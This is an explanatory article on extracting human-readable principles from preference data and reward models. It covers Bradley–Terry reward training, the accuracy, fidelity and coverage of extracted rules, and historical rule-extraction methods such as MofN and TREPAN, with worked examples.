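# Extracting readable principles from preference data and reward models

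## Preference data, reward models, and how an extracted rule is judged

AI developers train chat assistants partly on human choices. A person reads a prompt with two answers and marks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these choices and use them to train the assistant to give the sort of answer that people picked. Many developers first train a separate neural network, called a reward model, to predict the choices, and then train the assistant to write answers that this network scores highly.

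A preference dataset may show that a person chose answer A over answer B, and a reward model may give A a score of 1.3 and B a score of 0.4, but neither includes the reasons A was better. Extracting readable principles means trying to recover those reasons as short rules, such as "prefer the more concise answer". *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) describes several uses for such rules. A developer could find biases in the choices, understand why one model outranks another, or edit the rules to suit a particular user or group. Reading the data by hand is rarely practical because there are too many answers and they are too long.

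### Preference pairs

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers and a label that records which answer the annotator, a person or an AI system, chose. Some datasets instead hold rankings of several answers, numerical ratings or written critiques. According to the book *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), pairs remain common because they are simple and fit standard statistical models of choice. People also tend to find comparing two answers easier than scoring one.

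A label records a person's judgement, which depends on their instructions and culture and is often made in a hurry. Two reasonable annotators may therefore pick different answers to the same prompt. One may choose the longer answer because it looks more helpful, while another may prefer a confident answer even when it is wrong. This disagreement limits how accurately any rule can predict individual labels. If, for every pair in a dataset, seven in ten annotators would pick the first answer, no rule can match more than about 70% of the labels, even if it always predicts the majority's choice.

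Findeis and colleagues cite earlier work in which annotators sometimes favoured assertiveness or correct grammar over truth. An accurate list of principles for such data has to include rules that reflect these biases, even though the annotators would probably not endorse them.

### How a reward model learns from pairs

A reward model usually starts out as a language model. Developers add a small output layer that turns the network's internal state at the end of an answer into one number, the reward. Write r(a) for the number that the network gives to answer a under some prompt. Training ties these numbers to the annotators' choices through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

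P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5. If a leads b by one point, the probability that the annotator picks a is about 0.73, and a lead of two points raises it to about 0.88.

For each pair, training computes a penalty, −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), and adjusts the network to lower the average penalty over the dataset. When the chosen answer leads by one point, the penalty is about 0.31. When it trails by one point, the penalty is about 1.31, and the adjustment pushes the two scores towards the opposite order. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes this penalty as the default objective for training reward models on pairs. Statistically, the method is logistic regression on score differences, as *From Approximation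 to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, puts it.

The reward model then stands in for the annotators. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the early recipe, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Developers first tune a language model on roughly 10,000 example answers, then train a reward model on pairs from roughly 100,000 prompts (the InstructGPT team used 33,000). Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely while penalizing the language model for drifting too far from its starting point. Leading developers now run many more rounds, and some methods train the assistant directly on the pairs, without a reward model. An assistant trained with a reward model tends to pick up whatever that model scores highly, whether or not anyone intended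 it.

### Why one score hides the reasons

Annotators weigh many qualities at once, and a reward model has to squeeze all of them into a single number. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) treats the ideal reward as a weighted sum:

r(a) = w₁z₁(a) + w₂z₂(a) + …

Each z measures some quality of the answer, such as correctness or clarity, and each w is the weight of that quality. The network outputs only the total. Suppose one answer scores one point higher than the other because it is more accurate, and in another pair the winner scores one point higher because it is longer. The formula gives 0.73 for both pairs, and the output doesn't show which quality made the difference.

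The data may not settle the matter either. If the longer answer in a dataset is always the more accurate one, a reward model that responds only to length can fit every label as well as one that responds only to accuracy. The two models would disagree only when comparing a short correct answer with a long wrong one. Real datasets are less extreme, but the same paper describes a milder version of the problem, in which many of the chosen answers are detailed or polite and the model may give more weight to detail and politeness everywhere, including on prompts where neither matters.

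The formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding five points to every answer to a prompt changes no probability, and a reward of 3.2 means nothing on its own. The scores also impose a consistent order, so if a outscores b and b outscores c, then a must outscore c. But when annotators weigh qualities differently, a majority can prefer a to b, another b to c, and another c to a, and no set of scores reproduces that. *From Approximation to Emergence* accordingly treats Bradley–Terry as a local approximation to a more complicated process, not as a claim that human values fit on one scale.

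### Two targets: the annotators and the model

Anyone who extracts rules has to decide whether the rules should describe the annotators' choices or the behaviour of the trained model. A rule can be true of one and false of the other, even though the model learned from the choices.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested this with five features of AI-written prose: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). They used a language model to rewrite answers so that one feature increased while the rest stayed roughly the same. People judged 100 of these pairs for each feature, and a majority of three judgements decided each pair. The researchers also scored the pairs with four reward models trained on the same public preference dataset.

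On average, the features had a correlation of −0.12 with the human choices and +0.36 with the choices of a strong reward model. The rule "prefer the answer with more of these features" therefore roughly describes the reward model's choices but is slightly wrong for the human ones. Across all five features, model and human majority preferences conflicted in 39.4% of evaluations. For the reward models, the conflict rate was above 50% for jargon and vagueness but only about 15% for list formatting.

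This experiment can establish only so much, because the people who judged the rewritten answers had not labelled the training data, and rewritten answers are odder than natural ones. In a sample of the training data, when only one of the two answers used a list, annotators had picked that answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. It seems most likely that the reward models learned real but sometimes weak tendencies and then applied them too widely.

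Length shows a similar pattern. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that training on human feedback greatly amplifies a slight tilt towards longer answers in the preference data. It also reports that balancing the data by length weakened the link between length and reward, but lowered the model's overall match with the annotators and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favour the longer answer. "Prefer the longer answer" is apparently a good rule for some prompts and a bad one for others, so an unconditional rule for or against length misdescribes the annotators.

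Rules about the annotators help a developer audit a dataset or label new pairs by similar standards. A developer needs rules about a particular reward model to predict what an assistant will learn from it.

### Rules extracted afterwards and models built to be readable

Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, defined rule extraction as taking a trained network and its training data and producing a description that people can understand and that closely approximates the network's predictions. Extraction leaves the network unchanged, and the extracted rules can describe it inaccurately.

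The alternative is to build a model that is readable from the start, such as a short decision tree or a weighted sum of named qualities. Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019), in *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks*, call such models ante-hoc and explanations added after training post-hoc. The rules of an ante-hoc model are the model itself, so they necessarily match it. But the model may predict the annotators' choices less well, and a part named "clarity" may respond to something else. Schaaf and colleagues worked between the two approaches, training a network under a penalty that made the network easier for a small decision tree to imitate.

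### Five measures

The usual terms for judging extracted rules come from research on neural networks far smaller than today's language models. *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) includes four measures of rule quality in its taxonomy: accuracy, fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility. Coverage is not one of the four, but it appears as "completeness" in a review by El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*.

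Accuracy is the share of test cases on which the rules give the true label. With preference data, the "true label" is the annotator's choice, which is noisy. Fidelity is the share of test cases on which the rules give the same output as the model they came from.

Coverage is the share of cases on which the rules give a verdict. Preference rules often give none. For example, "prefer the answer that names its sources" can't decide between two answers that name no sources. Findeis and colleagues allow for this in their tests by letting a principle favour the first answer, favour the second, or count as not relevant to the pair. Accuracy and fidelity on covered cases can be high even when coverage is tiny, so neither figure means much without coverage.

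To measure consistency, a developer trains the network several times, extracts a list of rules each time, and counts how often all the lists give the same output on the same test cases. Because the measure compares only outputs, two lists worded quite differently can still be fully consistent.

Comprehensibility is the hardest criterion to define. Researchers usually measure it by size: the number of rules, the number of conditions in each, or, for a decision tree, the average number of tests before a prediction. Size is a weak guide for rules in ordinary language. "Prefer the more helpful answer" is one short rule, but it leaves nearly all of the judgment to whoever applies it. Often another language model, called a judge model, applies a list of such principles (a constitution). Accuracy and fidelity then depend on both the list and the judge.

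The first two measures can conflict. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, pointed out that whenever a network makes a mistake, a rule that copies the mistake loses accuracy and a rule that corrects it loses fidelity. He thought researchers had confused two goals: building an accurate and readable predictor, which should be judged without fidelity, and understanding the network, which should be judged without accuracy.

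### An invented example

Suppose a developer extracts a list of rules from a reward model and tests the rules on 100 new preference pairs. The rules produce a verdict on 80 pairs and none on the other 20. The results on the 80 pairs are as follows.

| | Reward model matches annotators | Reward model does not match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules match annotators | 52 | 6 | 58 |
| Rules do not match | 6 | 16 | 22 |
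| Total | 58 | 22 | 80 |

Coverage is 80 out of 100, or 80%. On the covered pairs, the rules and the reward model each have an accuracy of 58 out of 80, or 72.5%. Fidelity is the share of covered pairs on which the rules and the reward model pick the same answer. Both match the annotators on 52 pairs and both disagree with them on 16, so fidelity is 68 out of 80, or 85%.

Equal accuracy did not guarantee the 85% fidelity. With 58 matches each, the rules and the reward model could have agreed on all 80 pairs, for a fidelity of 100%. They could also have made their 22 mistakes each on different pairs. They would then have disagreed on 44 pairs and agreed on 36, a fidelity of 45%, which is below the 50% expected from coin flips. The claim that the extracted rules "perform as well as the reward model" would be true anywhere in that range. Two predictors with this accuracy that make their mistakes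 independently would agree on about 60% of pairs, so 85% is some evidence that the rules track the reward model, though with only 80 pairs the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way.

The remaining two measures, consistency and comprehensibility, need more information. If the developer retrains the reward model, extracts a second list, and finds that both lists give the same verdict on 70 of the 80 pairs, consistency is 87.5%. If the list has six rules with two conditions each, those counts are its comprehensibility score, though the score may be of limited value.

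If the developer needs a verdict on every pair and flips a coin for the 20 uncovered ones, the expected accuracy over all 100 falls to 68% and the expected fidelity to 78%.

Zhou's conflict appears when the developer tries to improve the rules. In six of the 12 disagreements, the reward model matches the annotators and the rules do not. Correcting the rules on those pairs raises accuracy to 80% and fidelity to 92.5%. In the other six, the rules match the annotators and the reward model does not. Changing the rules to follow the reward model there too raises fidelity to 100% but drops accuracy back to 72.5%. The developer should leave the rules unchanged on those six pairs if the goal is to label new pairs, but change them if the goal is to find out what the reward model has learned, because the rules then need to describe where it departs from the annotators.

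## Reading rules from the weights of small networks, 1988–1996

Researchers were extracting rules from neural networks long before anyone trained a reward model. El Mekkaoui and colleagues date the first method to 1988. They found many papers from the 1990s and fewer afterwards, possibly because interest in neural networks declined. Early networks were small enough for a program to go through them unit by unit and turn the weights into rules.

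Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, argued that extracting a list of rules from a network would help with two problems. People find it hard to trust a network on a real problem when nobody can tell why it gives a particular answer. It is also hard to transfer what a network has learned to another network, and nearly impossible to transfer it to a different kind of program.

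Medical diagnosis was one of the first applications. In 1988 Saito and Nakano described a diagnostic expert system (a program meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement) based on a neural network. *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* (Al Iqbal, 2011) summarises their method as a search for combinations of input values that switch on each output unit. If the inputs are symptoms and the outputs are diseases, each combination can be read as a diagnostic rule. Gallant developed a similar procedure that tests candidate combinations of inputs against the network.

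Even twenty yes/no symptoms allow more than a million combinations, so Saito and Nakano limited each rule to four conditions. According to Towell and Shavlik, they still got more than 400 rules for one of the network's 23 output units.

### Networks built from rules

Towell and Shavlik made the problem easier by choosing which networks to extract rules from. They converted rules that specialists already believed into a network, trained it on examples, and then converted it back into rules. They intended the final rules to be a corrected version of the originals.

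A program called KBANN did the first conversion, from rules to a network. Suppose the starting rules are that A holds if B and C hold, that B holds either if H is absent or if F is absent and G is present, and that C holds if I and J are present. KBANN creates a unit for each letter, plus an extra unit for each of the two ways of reaching B. It puts heavy weights on the links that correspond to conditions in the rules. It also adds links with very small weights elsewhere, so that training can bring in conditions the specialists left out. Before training, the network gives the same answers as the rules.

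Ordinary training then adjusts all the weights to fit labelled examples. The hidden units, which sit between the inputs and outputs, start with names such as "B" and "C". If they keep their meaning during training, extracted rules can refer to them by name.

### Subset search

Each unit multiplies every incoming signal by the weight of its link, adds up the results, and compares the total with a threshold. Its output is sigmoid(s(total − threshold)), where s sets how steep the curve is. Reward models use the same curve for score differences. The output is near 1 when the total is well above the threshold and near 0 when it is well below.

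If every incoming signal is either 0 or 1, each link contributes its full weight or nothing. To extract a rule for the unit, one then finds sets of links whose weights are sure to push the total above the threshold, whatever the other links carry. A link with a negative weight can only lower the total, so it appears in a rule only as a "not" condition.

The simplest version of subset search first checks whether any single link is enough. It then tries all pairs, all triples and so on, and writes a rule for each set that succeeds. Finally, it deletes redundant rules, such as "B and C and D" when "B and C" is enough.

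A unit with n incoming links has 2^n subsets of links, so a full search is only possible for small units. Towell and Shavlik wrote a version that caps the number of rules. It looks for a limited number of sets of positive links whose total weight exceeds the threshold. For each of these, it looks for sets of negative links strong enough to bring the total back below the threshold. Under the resulting rule, the unit is on when the whole positive set is present and none of the negative sets is complete. With the caps they chose, the program found about 300 rules for each of their two real problems.

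### The M-of-N method

Towell and Shavlik noticed that subset rules often differed only slightly from one another. In one example, a unit had four links of equal strength, three positive and one negative, and the search returned four rules. Together they mean "at least 3 of these 4 conditions hold", with the negative link counted as a "not" condition.

The saving grows quickly with the size of the group. Written as plain conjunctions (lists of conditions joined by "and"), the rule "at least 5 of these 10 conditions hold" becomes 252 rules, one for each choice of five conditions, with 1,260 conditions in total.

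Towell and Shavlik's method, which they called MofN, looks for rules of this compact kind directly. It has six steps:

1. Group the links into each unit by weight. The program keeps merging the two closest groups until no two groups are within 0.25 of each other.
2. Replace each weight with the average of its group, so that the links in a group become interchangeable.
3. Drop the groups that don't matter. The program first drops any group that can never change whether the total exceeds the threshold. It then runs the training examples through the network and drops any group that none of them needs.
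4. Keep the weights fixed and retrain only the thresholds, with a steeper sigmoid (s of 5 or more), because the earlier steps may have changed when units switch on.
5. Write each unit as one rule with a weighted count of conditions and a threshold.
6. Where possible, remove the weights and thresholds by listing the combinations that succeed.

The last step can turn one rule into several. In one example, four conditions have a weight of 5.1 each, three have a weight of 3.5 each, and the threshold is 10. The unit is on if two of the first group hold (10.2), if one of the first and two of the second hold (12.1), or if all three of the second hold (10.5). These three short rules cover what would otherwise take 19 plain conjunctions. The program keeps the weighted version if rewriting it would produce more than five rules.

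### A unit with seven inputs

In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik worked through a unit with seven yes/no inputs, A to G, and a threshold of 10.9. The weights are near 6.1 for inputs A, C and F and near 1.1 for the other four.

Steps 1 and 2 produce two groups, three links at exactly 6.1 and four links at exactly 1.1. In step 3 the program checks whether the light group can ever make a difference:

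| Heavy inputs present | Total with no light inputs | Total with all four light inputs | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.4 | off |
| 1 | 6.1 | 10.5 | off |
| 2 | 12.2 | 16.6 | on |
| 3 | 18.3 | 22.7 | on |

In every row, the light inputs don't change whether the unit is on, so the program drops them. The unit is then on if 6.1 times the number of active heavy inputs exceeds 10.9. That takes at least two heavy inputs, so the final rule is "2 of {A, C, F}". Subset search on the same unit would check 7 single links and 21 pairs to find "A and C", "A and F" and "C and F". Every larger set that succeeds contains one of these pairs.

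The margin in the second row is small. If the threshold were 10.4, one heavy input and all four light ones would switch the unit on, as they do in 3 of the 128 possible inputs. If no training example had that pattern, the second check in step 3 would still drop the light group. "2 of {A, C, F}" would then match the unit on 125 of 128 inputs, and a reader could not tell from the rule which three it gets wrong. Towell and Shavlik acknowledged that errors like this build up across a network, and that the only sure way to avoid them is to copy out every unit and link.

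### Results on DNA

Towell and Shavlik tested the method on two problems from molecular biology. The first was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA where a cell starts reading a gene. They had 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, each 57 letters long. The starting rules, taken from the biological literature, were too strict to recognise any promoters and therefore scored 50%.

The second problem was to find splice junctions, the boundaries between the parts of a gene that a cell keeps and the parts it cuts out. Towell and Shavlik used 1,000 of the 3,190 available examples and 21 textbook rules. The rules classified 61% of examples correctly. On both problems they repeatedly trained on part of the data and tested on the rest.

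On promoters, the MofN rules were significantly more accurate than subset rules and more accurate than the rules from three programs that don't use a neural network. Their accuracy was not significantly different from that of the networks. On splice junctions, the MofN rules, the networks and two of the three other programs did not differ significantly in accuracy, while subset rules were much worse. The third program could not handle the problem.

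The extracted rules were fairly short. Subset search produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions for promoters and 364 rules with 1,072 conditions for splice junctions. MofN described a promoter network with about 3,000 links in nine rules. Some of the nine are still hard to read because they contain weighted sums with positive and negative terms, and Towell and Shavlik called them "somewhat murky".

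One finding seems to concern DNA as well as the network. A third of the starting theory was about the twist of the DNA helix, and the trained network had learned to ignore that third. One of the other programs, which edits the rules directly, also dropped it. Because two different methods agreed, Towell and Shavlik took this as evidence against the biological hypothesis behind that part of the theory.

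Their fidelity figures are less comfortable. The table gives them for the examples that the network had trained on.

| Problem and method | Overall | When the network was right | When the network was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splice junctions, subset search | 86% | 87% | 38% |
| Splice junctions, MofN | 93% | 95% | 31% |
| Promoters, subset search | 87% | 90% | 24% |
| Promoters, MofN | 99% | 98% | 10% |

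The last row can't be quite right as printed, because 98% and 10% can't average to 99%. Networks make few mistakes on their own training examples, so the last column is based on a small number of cases. Even so, the drop is large in all four rows. The rules reproduced the network's correct answers well but its mistakes badly, and this was barely visible in the overall fidelity, which was above 90%.

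### Results where the true rules are known

Nobody could check the rules extracted for DNA against the true rules, so Towell and Shavlik also used the MONKS problems, an artificial benchmark of 432 figures described by six features such as head shape and jacket colour. In the first problem, a figure is a monk if its head and body have the same shape or if its jacket is red. In the second, a figure is a monk if exactly two of six properties hold. The second definition takes 15 rules with six conditions each when written as plain conjunctions, but only one rule in M-of-N form, which requires that at least two of the six properties hold and not at least three.

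They damaged the true rules, built a network from the damaged version, and trained it on growing samples until the network and both sets of extracted rules classified all 432 figures correctly. In all but one of the conditions they plotted, MofN rules needed fewer examples than the network to do this. On the first problem, MofN recovered the original rules for four of the five kinds of damage and added some useless conditions in the fifth. On the second problem, it found the correct rules whenever it learned the concept. But seven of the 15 kinds of damage to the second problem's rules left a network that couldn't fit its training examples, and the rules extracted from those networks were rarely good.

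Extracted rules can outperform the network they describe, which Towell and Shavlik attribute to overfitting. The networks had picked up accidental patterns in the training examples and stored them in many weak links, and steps 2 and 3 remove weak links. Their results on the promoter problem support this explanation. When they changed the training to reduce overfitting, the networks improved, the rules stayed about the same, and an earlier advantage of the rules disappeared.

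The clean-up helps a biologist who wants to know what makes a promoter, but it removes weak links that affect the network's answers. Zhou described this conflict between accuracy and fidelity a decade later.

### What the method takes for granted

The method treats every unit as either on or off, but a real unit's output can fall in between. In the seven-input example with an ordinary sigmoid (s = 1), the unit outputs 0.79 when A and C are present, which the rule counts as on, and 0.40 when A and all four light inputs are present, which it counts as off. If A and C are themselves hidden units that output only 0.79 each, they contribute 9.6 between them. That is below the threshold, so the unit stays off in a case where the rule turns it on. The steeper sigmoid in step 4 reduces this problem by changing the two outputs to 0.999 and 0.12 (s = 5).

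The method also relies on units keeping their meaning during training. Towell and Shavlik found that units usually did, but cited earlier work suggesting that this may not hold in general. They expected trouble when the starting rules lack a concept that the task requires, because training then changes an existing unit to represent it. The extracted rule would keep the unit's old name and mislead readers.

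For the same reason, the method doesn't work on networks with random starting weights, which almost everyone uses. Their links don't fall into neat groups, and their hidden units have no names. The two DNA problems may also have suited the method unusually well. A protein binds to a promoter if enough of several possible bonds form, which is an "at least M of these N" condition.

None of these conditions holds for a reward model based on a language model. Its inputs are text, its internal units take graded values, and nobody assigns the units a meaning in advance.

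Other researchers tried to reduce the computation the search required. Alexander and Mozer proposed weight templates, patterns of weights that correspond to particular logical expressions, and looked for the template closest to a unit's actual weights. For plain "and" and "or" rules, the computation this takes grows linearly rather than exponentially.

### How hard extraction is in general

Such shortcuts help with particular kinds of rules, but there is probably no efficient method that works in general. In *On the complexity of rule extraction from neural networks and network-querying*, Golea (1996) showed that extracting rules from a trained network is NP-hard in many cases. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows reasonably with its size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Golea found that extracting rules directly from the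 data is also NP-hard in many cases, so training a network first does not remove the difficulty. These results concern the worst case, and rules may still be easy to extract from a particular small network.

Even checking an extracted rule is hard. In *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, Wurm (2025) studied networks of ReLU units, the most common kind today, which output their total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. He proved that deciding whether a rule holds for every possible input is co-NP-complete, for both ordinary if-then rules and M-of-N rules. A single counterexample refutes a rule and is quick to check, but confirming that none exists is hard.

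Wurm's proof starts from a problem known to be hard, deciding whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a given logical formula. He builds a network whose output reaches 1 if some choice satisfies the formula and otherwise stays below 1. The rule "the output is always below 1" then holds only if no choice satisfies the formula, so a fast way to check rules would also be a fast way to decide whether the formula can be satisfied.

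Fidelity scores avoid this difficulty because they only measure agreement on a sample, but even a score of 100% doesn't show that the rules hold outside that sample.

### What exact extraction costs

Exact extraction is possible for a small enough network. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) extracts rules that match the network on every possible input. It uses the linearity of a ReLU unit within each region of its inputs, and drops the assumption that units are switches. The inputs must be categories, so the researchers first sorted numbers such as age into three ranges.

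The algorithm works forward from the inputs. For each unit in the first layer, it lists the combinations of categories that make the unit's total positive and those that don't, and records the unit's formula for each combination. For each unit in the next layer, it merges the lists of the units that feed into that unit, adds up their formulas, and splits the combinations wherever the new total changes sign. At the output, it keeps the combinations for which the network's output is yes.

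Lal and Mithal illustrate this with a tiny network that predicts whether a tomato is ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and size (small, medium or big). Both hidden units output 1 for red tomatoes that are medium or big, and 0 for all others. The output unit predicts that the tomato is ripe when their outputs add up to at least 1. The algorithm therefore returns "red and medium" and "red and big".

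They then trained networks with only nine hidden units on four public datasets. The first is for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the others concern contraceptive use, nursery admissions and whether a car is acceptable. Because the full rule lists were long, they also made short lists of only the rules that apply to at least one training example.

| Dataset | Rules in the exact list | Rules in the short list | Fidelity of the short list | Fidelity on the network's test errors |
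|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Contraception | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Cars | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

The exact list always has a fidelity of 100%, but for the income network, which has nine hidden units, it needs 12,802 rules. That is about seven times the 1,793 rules it would take to list every distinct "yes" case in the training data, and too long for anyone to read as an explanation. Some of this length comes from the algorithm, which always considers the features in a fixed order and so splits some general rules into several narrower ones.

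Shortening the income list to the algorithm's 553 most relevant rules, about 4% of the total, barely reduced its fidelity, and it still matched the network on 99.2% of test cases. Far fewer rules were removed from the nursery list (38) and the car list (19), and their overall fidelity stayed high. But on the test cases that the network got wrong, these short lists agreed with it only slightly more than half the time. Both agreement rates probably rest on few cases. The fractions reported for the car data are consistent with 13 errors in total, of which the short list matched seven.

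The likely reason is that Lal and Mithal dropped the rules that applied to no training example. Those rules describe what the network does with combinations it has never seen, where it is more likely to be wrong, so dropping them leaves out many of its mistakes. A developer who extracts rules from a reward model to find where it departs from the annotators would have the same problem, because a short list of rules can have a fidelity of 98% overall and still be close to chance on the cases where the model and the annotators disagree.

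## Learning rules from a network's answers, 1994–1999

In the mid-1990s, some researchers began to extract rules from neural networks without looking at their weights. They ran a network to label inputs, then had a second program learn readable rules from those labels. El Mekkaoui and colleagues call methods that use only a network's inputs and outputs "pedagogical" and methods that go through it unit by unit "decompositional".

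Saito and Nakano, and later Gallant, had tested candidate rules against a whole network, but their programs had to search through the possible rules. Craven and Shavlik (1994), in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, proposed treating extraction as a learning problem instead. Their program learned conjunctions and M-of-N rules from the training examples and from queries to the network. They reported that it was more efficient than search.

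Each 1994 query tested whether the network gives class C to every example that meets certain conditions. Craven explains in his thesis that this is easy to answer for a network without hidden units, but harder for one with them. Without hidden units, a program can set each unspecified feature to its least favourable value and check the result. With hidden units, a feature may have no single least favourable value, since its effect can depend on the other features.

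### Thrun's interval method

Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (1995) offered a way to answer such questions. His method uses the weights, so it is not purely pedagogical. But its rules connect inputs directly to outputs, and the hidden units don't need to be on/off switches or have a meaning.

To check a rule of the form "if the inputs lie in these ranges, the class is yes", the method starts by assuming that the inputs lie in the ranges but the class is no. It gives each unit an interval of possible outputs, then narrows the intervals layer by layer, forward from the inputs and backward from the output, using linear programming (a standard technique for finding the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under constraints). If the constraints contradict each other, the assumption is false, and the rule holds for every input in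 the ranges.

An invented network has one input x and two hidden units, whose outputs are sigmoid(x) and sigmoid(−x). The class is yes if the two outputs add up to more than 0.5. They always add up to 1, so the class is always yes. The rule to check is "if x is between −2 and 2, the class is yes". In that range, each hidden output lies between 0.12 and 0.88. Gallant's method only works forward from these intervals, which allow a sum as low as 0.24, so it would leave the rule unproven. Thrun's method also works backward from the case where the class is not yes, so the sum is at most 0.5. Since each unit contributes at least 0.12, neither can exceed 0.38. That requires x to be below −0.49 for the first unit and above 0.49 for the second. No x satisfies both, so the rule is proven.

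A rule that fails the check may still be true, because the method analyses each layer of weights separately, which can leave the intervals too wide to reveal a contradiction.

To find rules, Thrun started from a single input, for which the rule is trivially true, and widened the ranges in small steps as long as the check succeeded. He tried this on a network that predicted the position of a robot arm from the angles of its five joints. The rules had to separate safe positions from those in which the arm would hit its table. Under one rule, the arm was safe whenever the second joint was at most 90.5° and the third at most 27.3°. This rule used only two of the ten possible bounds and covered 17.1% of all configurations.

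Other rules were much narrower. On average, the first 10 rules covered 30.2% of the space, the first 100 covered 47.8%, the first 1,000 61.6%, and the first 10,000 84.4%. (Thrun also writes that 11 rules cover more than half, which doesn't fit these figures.) The uncovered part lay mostly near the boundary between safe and unsafe, where a user would most want a rule. So the rules always match the network on the cases they cover, but the method needs many of them and still leaves some cases uncovered. Thrun doubted that any technique could turn arbitrary networks into rule sets that are both accurate and compact, and wrote that "neural networks are their own best description".

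### TREPAN

Craven and Shavlik gave up the guarantee in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996). Their program, TREPAN, uses the network only to classify complete inputs, one at a time. Any classifier can do this, so TREPAN puts no conditions on how the network is built or trained.

The result is a decision tree, a branching series of tests that ends in a prediction. Craven chose trees after his experience with the 1994 program, which produced lists of rules. As a list grows, it gets harder to find the inputs that no rule covers yet. A tree covers every input from the start, so the program only has to find the places where the tree's fidelity is poor.

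TREPAN works as follows:

1. It runs the training examples through the network and replaces their true labels with the network's predictions.
2. It picks the end point (leaf) of the current tree with the highest value of reach × (1 − fidelity). Reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity is measured on those inputs only.
3. It makes sure that it has enough inputs at that leaf, at least 1,000 in the 1996 experiments. If too few training examples get there, it generates new inputs that pass all the tests on the way, and has the network label them.
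4. It finds the single-feature test that best separates the network's labels. It then tries to turn this into an M-of-N test by adding conditions, so that "2 of {a, b}" may become "2 of {a, b, c}" or "3 of {a, b, c}".
5. It closes a new branch if the network almost certainly gives nearly all inputs there the same class. Otherwise the branch joins the queue for step 2.
6. It stops when the queue is empty or the tree reaches a size limit, which was 15 tests in 1996.

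Step 2 makes the program use its limited number of tests where they raise overall fidelity most. A leaf that 40% of inputs reach, with a fidelity of 90%, scores 0.04. A leaf that 5% of inputs reach, with a fidelity of 50%, scores 0.025. TREPAN therefore works on the first leaf, even though the second has lower fidelity.

Step 3 addresses a weakness of ordinary tree programs, which have less data for choosing each successive test. One of the datasets has 303 heart patients, about 270 of them in the training set. After four rounds of two-way tests, each branch has an average of 17 patients, which is very little for choosing a fifth test.

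### How the trees compared

Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with two programs that learn trees directly from the data. The widely used C4.5 has one feature per test, and ID2-of-3 uses M-of-N tests. The four problems were diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters in DNA (468 examples, a harder set than Towell and Shavlik's), recognising stretches of DNA that code for proteins (20,000 examples), and identifying the party of members of the US Congress from their votes (435 examples, with the most predictive vote removed). All figures are for cases not used in training.

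| | Heart | Promoters | Protein coding | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, network | 84.5% | 90.6% | 94.1% | 92.2% |
| Accuracy, C4.5 | 71.0% | 84.4% | 90.3% | 89.2% |
| Accuracy, ID2-of-3 | 74.6% | 83.5% | 90.9% | 87.8% |
| Accuracy, TREPAN | 81.8% | 87.6% | 91.4% | 90.8% |
| Fidelity, TREPAN | 94.1% | 85.7% | 92.4% | 95.9% |
| Tests in tree, C4.5 | 17.5 | 11.2 | 155.0 | 20.1 |
| Tests in tree, ID2-of-3 | 15.7 | 12.6 | 66.0 | 19.2 |
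| Tests in tree, TREPAN | 11.8 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 11.2 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than the directly trained trees on all four problems, and significantly more accurate on all but the promoters problem. They also had fewer tests. On protein coding, TREPAN's tree had ten tests and was slightly more accurate than C4.5's tree, which had 155.

If the network and the tree had the accuracies in the table but made their mistakes independently, they would still agree on 72% of heart cases, 81% of promoters, 87% of protein-coding cases and 84% of votes. The 94.1% fidelity on heart disease is far above that baseline, so the tree matches the network closely there. The 85.7% fidelity on promoters is only about five points above it, and the tree seems to have reached its accuracy there partly in a different way from the network.

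Al Iqbal later objected to the whole approach, arguing that if the goal is a tree, it makes more sense to train one directly on the data, since the network is itself partly wrong. The table gives a partial answer. A tree can apparently benefit from the network's ability to smooth over noise in the labels and to label as many new inputs as the program needs. The 1996 comparison doesn't separate these two advantages.

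The answer also holds only for problems where networks beat trees, which Craven says is why he chose them. In his thesis he reran the comparison on six problems, with up to 31 tests per tree and at least 10,000 inputs behind each decision. Fidelity ranged from 89.1% to 96.8%. For one problem he used a group of twenty networks with nearly 11,000 parameters in total, which would have been hard for any method that reads weights. TREPAN lost to an improved ID2-of-3 on one problem, predicting the stress pattern of English words, by 83.9% to 85.3%. Craven attributed this largely to the size limit, since the ID2-of-3 trees averaged 137 tests and TREPAN's averaged 26.

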